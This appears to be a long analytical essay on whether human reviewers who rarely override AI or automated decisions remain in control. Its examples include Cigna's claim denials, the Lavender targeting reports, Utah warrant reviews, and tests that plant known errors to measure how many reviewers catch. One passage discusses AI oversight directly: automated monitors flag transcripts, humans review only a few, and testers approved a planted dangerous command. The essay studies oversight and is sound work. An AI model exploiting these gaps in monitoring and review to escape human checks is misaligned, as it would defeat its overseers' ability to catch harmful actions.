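Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, describes how self-interest can matter to what people do without causing it. He argues that people mostly act out of habit, friendship or politeness, but if acting that way is about to seriously harm their interests, "alarm bells" ring and they start to consider their own advantage. Until then self-interest has only virtual control, meaning that it would influence what they do if things went off course.

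He compares this to a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts don't make the ball roll, and they never touch it if nothing pushes it, but they are the reason it would stay on course if something did. If we extend Pettit's idea to a subject he was not discussing, a tool's good design is the reason most of its drafts are sound, and the referee is the reason a bad one would not go out.

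Unlike a post in the path of a stray ball, a referee can fail to notice a bad draft, so she needs something to prompt her. Pettit's alarm bells include a situation that is out of the ordinary, one that has gone badly before, and a gradual drift in results. A referee might look harder at an unusual appeal, or at a type of case that the tool got wrong last month. But none of these signs would alert her if the tool failed to read a document in an ordinary appeal. If 60% of wrong drafts come with a warning sign and she corrects 90% of those, she catches only 54% of wrong drafts unless she also checks drafts that look normal.

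*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that "being in control is an active state". Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it would happen whatever anyone did. The paper's account of control includes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and sensing is an activity even when no intervention follows. A thermostat keeps measuring the temperature while the boiler is off, and the attentive instructor was doing something similar when she watched the road. So a person can go for months without intervening and still be in control, but only if that person, or something reliable acting for them, keeps checking.

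People can also control something by setting its terms in advance. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) imagines that you spend too much on impulsive weekend trips, so you give a friend your passport and ask them to return it only at a week's notice. When the friend refuses to return it on a Friday night, they are carrying out your decision. A developer who forbids a coding agent to delete files has made the same kind of arrangement. But you keep control of the passport only while the friend sticks to the terms and you can still get it back by giving notice. If nobody at a company still knows how to change the agent's restrictions, the company has lost some of its control, even if the restrictions work.

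### The presidential veto

A power that seems to be on standby may be having an effect all along. Hindriks (2021) raises this objection to Pettit in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*. Pettit suggests that American slavery, for example, could have continued from habit or ideology, with economic interest in reserve. Hindriks answers that slaveholders bought people on a market as cheap labour, so self-interest was plainly at work the whole time.

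One way to tell the two apart is to imagine taking the power away. Without the posts, the ball would roll just as straight as long as nothing pushed it. But if the US president could no longer veto bills, Congress would probably write different ones.

A bill that the president vetoes becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it again. Presidents vetoed 434 bills between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of those Congress passed, according to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*. That rate can understate the president's influence, because members of Congress who want a law have a reason to write one that the president will sign.

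Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year, Congress wants to spend $30 billion, and the president would like $15 billion. The president will veto anything above $20 billion, because it would be further from $15 billion than current spending is. If Congress knows this and lacks the two-thirds majorities to override a veto, it passes a bill for $20 billion and the president signs it. A count of vetoes would show zero, even though the veto power cut the bill by $10 billion. Political scientists use the term "anticipated reaction" for this kind of adjustment to what someone else would do.

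Cameron explains that in models of this kind, a veto happens when Congress misjudges what the president will accept, or when both sides gamble on whether Congress can override it. The veto rate therefore depends partly on how well Congress can predict the president, and perfect prediction could bring it close to zero.

Cameron's evidence that the veto shapes bills comes mostly from cases where the president threatened or used it. Congress often compromised after a threat, and when it passed a vetoed bill again, the votes suggested that the new version had moved towards the president's position. How much the veto shapes bills that never draw a threat is unknown, because there has been no president without the power to compare. Comparing periods when the president's party did and did not control Congress doesn't solve the problem, because presidents also propose different laws in those periods.

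### Splitting the rate by stakes

Presidents vetoed 2% of bills on average, but as many as 20% of very important bills passed while the other party controlled Congress. The average is low because trivial bills far outnumber important ones. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the century's most important labour laws, and a week later he vetoed a bill to compensate the guardian of a boy named Hunter Hoagland. The two vetoes count equally in the total. Congress overrode the Taft-Hartley veto within three days, so the bill became law anyway, while nobody challenged the Hoagland veto.

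An overall override rate doesn't show whether reviewers intervene in the most serious cases. For example, two offices could each review 1,000 draft decisions, 50 of which could lead to someone losing their home, and each override 20, a rate of 2%. One office might override 10 of the 50 serious drafts, or 20%, while the other overrides only routine ones. Separate rates for serious and routine cases would show an auditor where to look first, although they wouldn't prove that the second office was careless, since all 50 of its serious drafts may have been right.

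Drafts have to be sorted by importance before anyone knows which ones reviewers rejected. Cameron's categories rely partly on how much coverage a bill received, and a veto may attract coverage. If so, some bills count as important because the president vetoed them, and the 20% figure is too high. Similarly, an office that labelled cases "serious" after a referee had objected to them would make its referees look more vigilant than they are.

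### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In the late 1970s many people thought that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair business practices, had escaped from Congress's control. Those who believed that regulators ran themselves pointed out that Congress seldom held hearings about them and gave little thought to their budgets or appointments. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), the economists Weingast and Moran argued that the same facts were consistent with congressional control. A congressional committee can cut an agency's budget or subject it to a hostile investigation, a threat they called a "club behind the door". An agency that knows this will do what the committee wants, so the committee will rarely need to act.

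Hearings can be rare whether a subcommittee fully controls an agency or has no control over it, so Weingast and Moran tested whether the FTC's work followed the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues.

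Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law about the cost of credit, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if the agency ignored its overseers.

After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran predicted from the earlier pattern that a fall this large would drastically reduce the share of Truth-in-Lending cases. But their estimates stop in 1976 and so do not show that the cases followed the new members' preferences.

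The FTC carried on with its ambitious consumer programme. The Senate held hostile hearings in 1979, and over the next two years Congress halted the agency's plan to restrict advertising aimed at children and curbed its powers. This is good evidence that Congress could punish the agency, because it did so once the agency and its overseers disagreed. It is weaker evidence that the agency anticipated what its overseers wanted. Weingast and Moran attribute the agency's delay in changing course to cases already under way and perhaps to a stubborn chairman, which may be right. But if disobedience can be explained as delay, their theory that Congress controls the agency is hard to refute.

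The earlier pattern could also have come from the popularity of consumer protection in those years, which could have influenced the senators and the FTC's staff separately. The Truth-in-Lending Act dates only from 1968, so the share of cases under it had to rise from zero whatever the subcommittee thought. It is difficult to separate one upward trend from another with only 13 years of data.

The agency and the subcommittee may also have agreed because they drew on the same people. The FTC's chairman from 1977 had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee and had written much of the law he later enforced. If senators arranged appointments like his, that was a form of control, and Weingast and Moran think committees do influence appointments. If they didn't, the senators were partly lucky, in Barry's terms.

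Even if the inference is sound, it shows control by a subcommittee, and Weingast and Moran stress that a subcommittee may be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole.

Weingast and Moran's method is probably more useful for AI than their finding. Suppose Nevada's agency issues new guidance saying that workers who quit over unpaid wages should usually get benefits. If the drafts change to match before any referee rejects one, people are controlling the tool through its instructions. If the drafts stay the same but referees reject more of them, the referees are in control. If neither changes and such workers keep losing their appeals, nobody is in control on this point. This test applies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition over time. Because the agency picks the date of the change, a common cause is easier to rule out than it was for the FTC.

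### Does a machine anticipate objections?

The unused veto shapes bills because members of Congress want their bills to become law and know roughly what the president will refuse. A drafting tool may have neither this motive nor this knowledge. If its software and instructions stay fixed, it will produce the same draft for a referee who would reject it as for one who would sign anything, so the referee's power to reject has no influence on the drafts. That power can still protect claimants, but only if the referee notices the errors herself.

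The analogy works better when someone adjusts the tool. Its makers might retrain it on rejected drafts, or the agency might add referees' common objections to its instructions. A vendor may also adjust it in advance to keep a customer. The 90% standard in Google's contract with Nevada gave the company a reason to find out what state workers would accept.

Retraining of this kind depends on referees sometimes objecting. When the president vetoes a bill, Congress learns something about what he will accept, and Cameron notes that when he doesn't threaten a veto, his silence implies consent. Referees who sign drafts without reading them also appear to consent. If the tool's makers treat every signature as approval, they will train it to repeat the mistakes that nobody noticed.

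A tool can also adapt to what reviewers object to instead of what is wrong. Of 1,000 drafts, Ben, the reviewer who missed most errors in the earlier example, rejected 20 of the 200 wrong ones and 30 correct ones that looked odd to him. If the makers retrain the tool until nothing it writes looks odd to Ben, and this also corrects the 20 errors he found, his override rate drops from 5% to zero, but 180 of every 1,000 rulings are still wrong. Ben has influenced the tool, and a defender of the agency could truthfully say that the tool anticipates his objections. But he has no control over the errors he can't see, which are the ones that matter most.

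Before concluding that an override rate is low because the tool was adjusted to anticipate referees' objections, we would want to know who adjusted it, when, and in response to which objections. An agency should be able to find this in its own records and its vendor's. If nobody adjusted the tool, the agency's claim to be in control depends entirely on whether the referees would catch a bad draft.

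### What readiness requires

A referee who would catch and stop a bad draft needs at least six things. They spell out Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for the case in which nothing has gone wrong yet:

| Requirement | What it would mean for a Nevada referee |
|---|---|
| Working means | Rejecting a draft stops the ruling from going out |
| Time | The time allowed is enough for the longest appeals as well as the average one |
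| Information | The referee can see the hearing record and tell which documents the tool used |
| Competence | The referee could still decide the appeal correctly without a draft |
| Willingness | The referee wants to get the ruling right, even when signing would be quicker |
| Protection from penalty | The investigation that follows a rejection doesn't count against the referee |

Strength in one of these requirements can't make up for the complete absence of another. An expert with unlimited time has no control if a rejection has no effect, and a working reject button is useless to someone who never sees the evidence. Small weaknesses also add up. If each of the six requirements holds for 90% of wrong drafts, and the failures are independent, all six hold for only about 53%. In practice the failures would probably overlap, since a referee having a bad week may be short of both time and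 patience. The figure would then be higher, but it could not exceed 90%.

Most of these requirements can lapse without anyone noticing, because a referee who seldom rejects a draft has few chances to find out whether she still can. For example, an agency might change its software so that rejected drafts go to a queue that nobody reads. If referees reject one draft in 20, someone will complain within days, but if they reject only one a year, the fault could last for most of that year.

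### An easy claim to make

The dispositional view gives a negligent organization a defence. An agency whose referees rejected nothing last year can say that they would have rejected anything that was wrong, and counting overrides cannot show that this is false. The sleeping instructor could say the same about her lesson. If we accept claims of readiness without evidence, we have to treat everyone who is nominally involved as being in control.

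The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is to tell from ordinary records whether a referee who rarely intervenes would catch its errors. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong and she reviews 500 a year, she sees an error about once every two years. Even a perfect record over a decade would include only about five errors, and the agency could confirm that record only if it had a way to find any she missed.

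But dispositions can be tested. A manufacturer can find out whether its vases are fragile by breaking a few in the factory, before customers drop any. An organization can likewise put known errors in front of its reviewers, as Anthropic's research vendor did with the dangerous command. Most of the testers approved it, though before the test someone could have argued that they were ready to stop a dangerous action and had simply not met one.

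Dowding's point about fragility implies that such a result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Referees who catch planted errors on a quiet morning, knowing that a test is under way, may not catch real ones at the end of a long week. It is reasonable to expect the agency to produce evidence that its referees would step in, even if someone could dismiss any bad result as unrepresentative, because the agency makes that claim and controls the referees' workload, their information and the test itself. Without such evidence, it can say only that its referees are allowed to reject a bad draft.

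## Do review times, edits and written reasons show that someone decided?

An agency that has never tested its referees may still have records of how they worked. Its software can log how long a referee had each draft open, what they changed and the reasons they gave, and an auditor can compare referees' decisions. Some of these records can prove that nobody read the files, but it is much harder to prove from them that somebody did.

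### Hours worked and cases signed

The simplest check needs only two numbers:

most time available per case = hours worked ÷ cases signed

Dividing a reviewer's working time by the number of cases they decided gives the average time per case. If that average is shorter than the least time anyone would need to read a file, the reviewer cannot have read them all. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica cites testimony in a case involving Aetna that one medical director, a doctor who decides claims for an insurer, can rule on 10,000 cases a year. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that leaves 12 minutes per case, which could be enough to read each file.

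Reported review times at Cigna, a large US insurer, left doctors little time to consider each claim. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the test or treatment on a bill matches a diagnosis for which the company considers it necessary. Cigna pays automatically if they match, and a medical director signs off on the denial if they don't. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials at a time.

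Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, but review time can be checked without it. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 denials for one medical director in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had 9.5 seconds for each. Cigna says its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even at 15 seconds per claim, that would have taken 504 hours, and she had 320. So either the spreadsheet is wrong or she did not review this information separately for every claim. Former Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet counted total denials, and the company did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about it.

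Cigna's better defence is that these claims need very little judgment. In a published rebuttal, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that patients have already had the treatment. More than 200 diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, and a doctor might see at a glance that a claim lists none of them. On this account, people made the real decision when they drew up the list. That may be a sensible way to pay for blood tests, but it doesn't mean a doctor decided each claim. The 94% figure also doesn't show how often a doctor who saw a mismatch refused to deny the claim, which is the number that matters most here.

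ProPublica reported that a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. Patients also sued, saying their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether services were medically necessary. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denies that its PxDx system is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. It says medical directors did make the decisions, because they used the system.

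In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, finding that its plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss*). The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it took the patients' allegations as true. It dismissed some of their other claims. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027.

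### Twenty seconds for a bombing target

In April 2024 the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, an AI system that, according to Fortune (2024), the Israeli military uses to identify people in Gaza for assassination. One source told +972 that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

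The source checked only that the target was a man, and that matters more than how long the check took. +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10%, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives examples of people who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a militant's phone number. A man flagged because of an inherited number would pass this check whether it took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

The military says that Lavender's data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. This describes what the rules require, so it and the source's account of what happened could both be true if officers ignored the rules. But +972 also reported that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring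 them to check thoroughly why it had chosen each person, which contradicts the military's account. The 20 seconds is one person's estimate of their own practice, so it doesn't establish the average. A record of what each analyst opened and found would be much better evidence than either side's description.

### Does the time rise with difficulty?

A short review can be a good one, since an experienced referee may know within a minute that an appeal arrived after the deadline and that nothing else in the file matters. Whether the same referee slows down for hard cases is more revealing than the length of a single review.

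Suppose three-quarters of an office's drafts are simple and the rest are complicated. Ana spends one minute on each simple draft and nine on each complicated one, while Ben spends three minutes on every draft. Both average three minutes, but only Ana's times suggest that a file's contents affect how she works.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) looks for this pattern in more than 33,000 search warrant applications reviewed by Utah judges from mid-2017 to early 2020. No AI was involved, but the judges' position resembles a Nevada referee's. A police officer fills in a template with the facts that are supposed to justify a search, and a judge reads it on a screen and approves or denies it. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds.

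If judges read every word, longer warrant applications should take longer to review. At 250 words a minute, an extra 1,000 words would add four minutes. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo calls the correlation between length and review time "extremely weak". He and his colleagues conclude that judges did not read many of the approved applications carefully, in full, or both.

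The correlation between an application's length and its review time could be weak for reasons other than careless review. The templates contain standard language that a judge can skip, and a long application may be easy to decide if one paragraph settles it. The recorded time also runs from when the judge opens the document to when the judge submits a decision, so it includes interruptions such as phone calls. Random interruptions would weaken the correlation even if every judge read every page.

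The fastest reviews are the most informative, because interruptions can only make a review look longer and nobody reads a 3,000-word application in 60 seconds. For slower reviews, de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long a judge should take. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some in which review had clearly failed, which is stronger evidence than the timings alone.

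They caution against simply blaming the judges, who handle these warrants alongside arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions during what they informally call "Signing Week". Quick approval also predates the software. A 1985 study they cite found a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds across 84 observed warrant proceedings.

### Changes of wording and changes of substance

If a referee corrects a draft, somebody must at least have opened it. An organization might therefore report how often its reviewers edit drafts, or how much they change. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of characters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. But the number of characters has little to do with the importance of the change:

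| Edit | Edit distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "terminated" becomes "ended" in a ruling | 6 | None |
| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" in a doctor's note | 1 | The dose is ten times higher |
| "neck" becomes "hip" in an insurance file | 4 | The insurer pays for a scan |
| The reviewer cuts a 300-character closing courtesy | 300 | None |

The change from "neck" to "hip" resembles a real case. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed files that Cigna's nurses had prepared. One nurse recommended refusing to pay for an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary. Day noticed that the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. In another file, the nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's, which would have led Cigna to refuse the baby an epilepsy evaluation.

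These corrections are good evidence that Day was deciding, because she could make them only by comparing the recommendation with the medical records. A doctor who rewrites an AI-drafted message to sound warmer has read it, but may not have checked whether its advice fits the patient. An auditor could sort edits into those that change the outcome, those that correct a fact and those that affect only the wording. The first two kinds would still need checking against the evidence, since a reviewer can replace a correct dose with a wrong one.

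A lack of edits proves little, because a good draft needs none. Referees can also easily raise their edit rate on purpose. If managers expected them to edit at least a third of drafts, a referee could change "terminated" to "ended" in every third one. Fildes and Goodwin suspected forecasters of something similar, making tiny adjustments to show that they were still doing their jobs.

### Reasons that anyone could have pasted

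Reviewers may not have written the reasons they give, so a written reason is not always better evidence of thought than a click. Day said that a Cigna doctor could deny a request by pasting in wording the nurse had already prepared, which people at the company called "click and close". Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that it was unaware of the term and would not tolerate the practice. It also said that denials take longer than approvals because doctors must review more clinical data and draft letters, but another former medical director said that denials were far quicker because the nurses supplied the wording. Comparing the nurses' drafts with the letters Cigna sent would show how often doctors added anything.

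Identical wording can be legitimate, since one explanation may fit 50 patients who had the same test for the same unlisted diagnosis. It is more suspicious when the cases differ in ways that matter. An auditor could remove the names from ten files and their ten explanations, then ask a colleague to match them. If the colleague can't, the explanations probably contain little about the individual cases.

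Even a specific reason can be a bad one. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. ProPublica asked how he could have documented one without a test. That reason suggests that someone had looked at his records, but it would rule out almost anyone's first test. An independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

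Written reasons are most useful to an auditor when they contain factual errors. Day once handled an appeal in which Cigna had rejected a test as unnecessary for a patient with a sexually transmitted disease, but the patient had toenail fungus. Whoever made the first decision had either not read the file or badly misread it.

A language model that drafts a denial can also draft a paragraph citing the claimant's dates, employer and testimony, so these details no longer suggest that a person looked them up. A short note that the referee wrote before seeing the draft would be better evidence, provided the software recorded when the referee wrote it. Where officials have to explain only why they rejected a recommendation, as with the Home Office's immigration tool, the record contains no reasons for the recommendations they accepted, which are the decisions most likely to have been made without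 thought.

### Differences between reviewers

Suppose five referees each take 1,000 drafts at random from the same pool, and each has a 5% chance of overriding any given draft. Their override rates would usually fall between about 3.6% and 6.4% by chance alone. Five rates between 4.9% and 5.1% would be suspiciously uniform, and an auditor might ask whether somebody had set a quota. If all five referees reported zero overrides, they might all be signing drafts without reading them, or the drafts might all be fine.

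Rates ranging from 1% to 12% would vary too much for chance to explain. They would show that at least some referees were affecting the results, but also that a claimant's benefits depended partly on which referee got the file. The referee with the 12% rate might be the only one reading the drafts, or might be rejecting every eighth draft unread, as Carla did with every twentieth.

This comparison works only if the referees see similar cases. In Utah, judges usually review warrants in on-call shifts of a week to a month, so an application generally goes to whoever is on duty. UConn Today reports that approval rates varied with judges' ideology and background. This suggests that the judges' own views influenced their decisions, although an officer who expects a refusal could wait for another judge's shift.

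Reviewers who decide for themselves on the evidence should mostly agree on clear cases and split on close ones. If they disagreed about equally often on both, that would look more like carelessness or personal habit.

### Judging staff by the trace

Cigna kept a monthly dashboard of its medical directors' work, with a "handle time" for each kind of case. A request for approval before treatment had four minutes. Cigna said this was the average time a decision took, while Day and others said it was the maximum. The dashboard also gave each doctor a score, which Rucker and Armstrong's formula reproduced exactly for 87% of them:

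score = (cases handled × handle time) ÷ hours worked

This is almost the same calculation as the check on hours worked and cases signed. Some of the doctors scored above 100%, which would worry an auditor because it means they got through cases faster than the handle time allowed. Day's managers thought her score was too low, and in October 2020 they told her to raise it to at least 70% or risk losing her job. A doctor who spent every working minute on cases with a four-minute handle time would have to average under 5 minutes 43 seconds per case to reach 70%, so one who took six minutes over each would fail.

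Cigna denies that the number is a productivity score or that the company ties doctors' pay to handle times. It also said the journalists' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, without saying how. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager named the volume of cases as one factor in raises and bonuses.

A minimum review time would allow careless reviews to look careful. If Utah required judges to spend five minutes on each warrant, a judge could open the document, do something else for five minutes and then approve it unread, and the log would look the same as if the judge had read it carefully. An organization can partly avoid this by leaving review times out of performance reviews and using them only to choose files for someone to reread.

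Day wanted Cigna to measure whether decisions were right. She said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them. The congressional committee's chair cited such figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance mainly for older Americans. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals overturned about 16% of all the refusals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials. To learn whether the other 95% of denials were right, the company would have to reopen a random sample of them.

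## How can one test whether reviewers would intervene?

Reopening past decisions shows how many errors reviewers let through, but when a tool makes few errors, it can take years to find enough of them. An agency can learn faster by planting errors in the drafts its reviewers check. Because it knows which drafts are wrong, it can see whether reviewers catch the errors and doesn't have to guess from review times or edits whether they were paying attention.

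### Planting an error

The agency first needs a set of realistic errors. Its audits and successful appeals are a good source because they contain mistakes the tool has made. The set should include omissions, which are easy to forget because they leave nothing on the page. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may not miss omissions in the same way, but Nevada's tool did make errors of this kind during testing.

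The agency then mixes the planted drafts into the ordinary queue at a low rate, perhaps three in every 100, at unpredictable times and in the usual format. The planted drafts must not take effect, so if a referee signs a planted denial, the software has to hold it back and return the tool's original draft to the referee for a proper review. Without that review, the claimant would get a ruling that nobody had checked.

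The agency also needs to measure false overrides, which it can do by planting drafts that experts have confirmed are correct and counting how many the referee rejects. It can't count every rejection of an ordinary draft as a false override, because some of those rejections will have corrected real mistakes. It should also follow a few rejected drafts through the system to make sure that a rejection actually stops a ruling.

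The result of a test also depends on where the error is planted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Planting a harmful transcript among those 50 would test the reviewers, but testing the whole process would require planting it before the monitors and filters decide what people see. If reviewers caught 90% of the harmful transcripts that reached them, but only 10% reached them, they would catch 9% of all harmful transcripts.

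### Fake guns at the airport

Airports have planted errors in this way for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports that the US aviation regulator was then introducing X-ray machines that displayed fictional images of items such as guns. The technique, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for between 1% and 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

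In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know whether the officers' scores were reliable and valid, since the EU requires extra training for those who score too low, and some airports use the scores to reward or penalize officers.

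Buser and colleagues compared officers' scores on the planted images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding the real item, so the planted images measure something useful. But officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting an officer who scores 90% on planted images to find 90% of real threats.

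Part of the reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images and judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in trays, compared with 8% of the images of bags. An officer who learns to spot badly placed images can get a high score without getting any better at finding guns. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a planted draft with a different font or a case number out of sequence.

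The airport's data also had no usable false-override rate. The machines counted how many ordinary bags officers rejected, but many of those contained a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so rejecting them was correct.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose referees catch all of the errors that an agency plants. How many does it take to show that they catch at least 95% of errors of that kind? If their true catch rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching every one of *n* planted errors would be:

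0.95ⁿ

For 59 errors this is about 0.048, and for any catch rate below 95% it is smaller still. A perfect run of 59 would therefore be surprising if the true rate were below 95%, and the agency can be 95% confident that it isn't. One miss raises the number needed considerably:

| Catch rate to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Planted errors needed if referees miss none | Needed if they miss one |
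|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The calculation is valid only if the planted errors are a representative sample of the errors the agency cares about. If all fifty-nine were versions of the same wrong citation, catching them would show only that referees recognize that citation.

A referee who reviews 500 drafts a year, 3% of them planted, would take almost four years to see 59 planted errors. An agency with 20 such referees could pool their results and reach that number in about ten weeks, but a referee who signs everything would barely change the pooled catch rate. She would receive about three of the 59 errors, and if she missed them all while her colleagues caught the rest, the agency's catch rate would still be 95%. Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment also couldn't show how reliable each tester was, because each saw only one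 planted command.

Comparing individuals takes more tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. It took roughly 100 planted images per officer to reach 0.7, which is good enough for a first indication. Reaching 0.9, the level they consider ideal when a score has consequences for someone's job, took 481 on average. The number needed rose over the four years because most officers were scoring so high that their scores differed little. Two missed drafts are therefore far too little evidence for an agency to retrain or discipline a referee.

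### Doctors with faulty drafts and wrong suggestions

Researchers have used planted errors to test doctors who work with AI. According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and planted errors in four of the replies. All but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply.

That result sounds slightly worse than it is, because catching all four errors is a demanding standard. A doctor who catches 80% of errors has only a 41% chance of catching four in a row. But if all 20 doctors had been that good, we would expect about eight to have caught all four, and only one did. More than one in five replies were faulty, so the doctors' poor results can't be explained by errors being rare.

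An older experiment shows how much a wrong suggestion can influence even very experienced people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who rated how suspicious breast X-rays looked, using a standard scale. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists each read 50 X-rays with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

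| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the X-rays wrong when the suggestion was wrong. As in the trial of physicians in Pakistan, some of the gap exists because good suggestions helped.

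AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent experiment that suggests one way this happens. The typical radiologist's detection of cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Eye-tracking showed that radiologists looked at these cases less, so some of them may have accepted the AI's suggestion without looking at the cancer for long enough to weigh the evidence.

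Low catch rates like these matter for any system that sends only doubtful outputs to a person. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that sends a person every output in which the AI's confidence is below a moving threshold, plus a few random spot checks of the rest. In the long run, it keeps the share of errors that nobody audits close to a level the user chooses, say 5%. But the guarantee about final decisions assumes that auditors correct every error they see. If they caught only 45% of the errors they saw, 57% of the AI's errors would get through instead of 5%. Planting errors among the outputs sent to auditors is a way to estimate how many they actually catch.

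### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

It would be unethical to plant wrong scores in real child-abuse cases, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some by accident. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports that a child is being neglected or abused. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk that the child will end up in care is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

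The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so some of the scores the tool displayed were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. If we treat the mistaken labels as planted errors, the workers caught 43% of them. They overrode somewhat fewer than 34% of the correct labels. The difference is modest, although a worker could have a good reason not to investigate a correctly scored family, such as a recent investigation.

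The workers seem to have been better at noticing when the tool underestimated the risk than when it overestimated it. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to the family receiving services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. When the tool overestimated the risk, there was no such clear pattern except among the highest scores.

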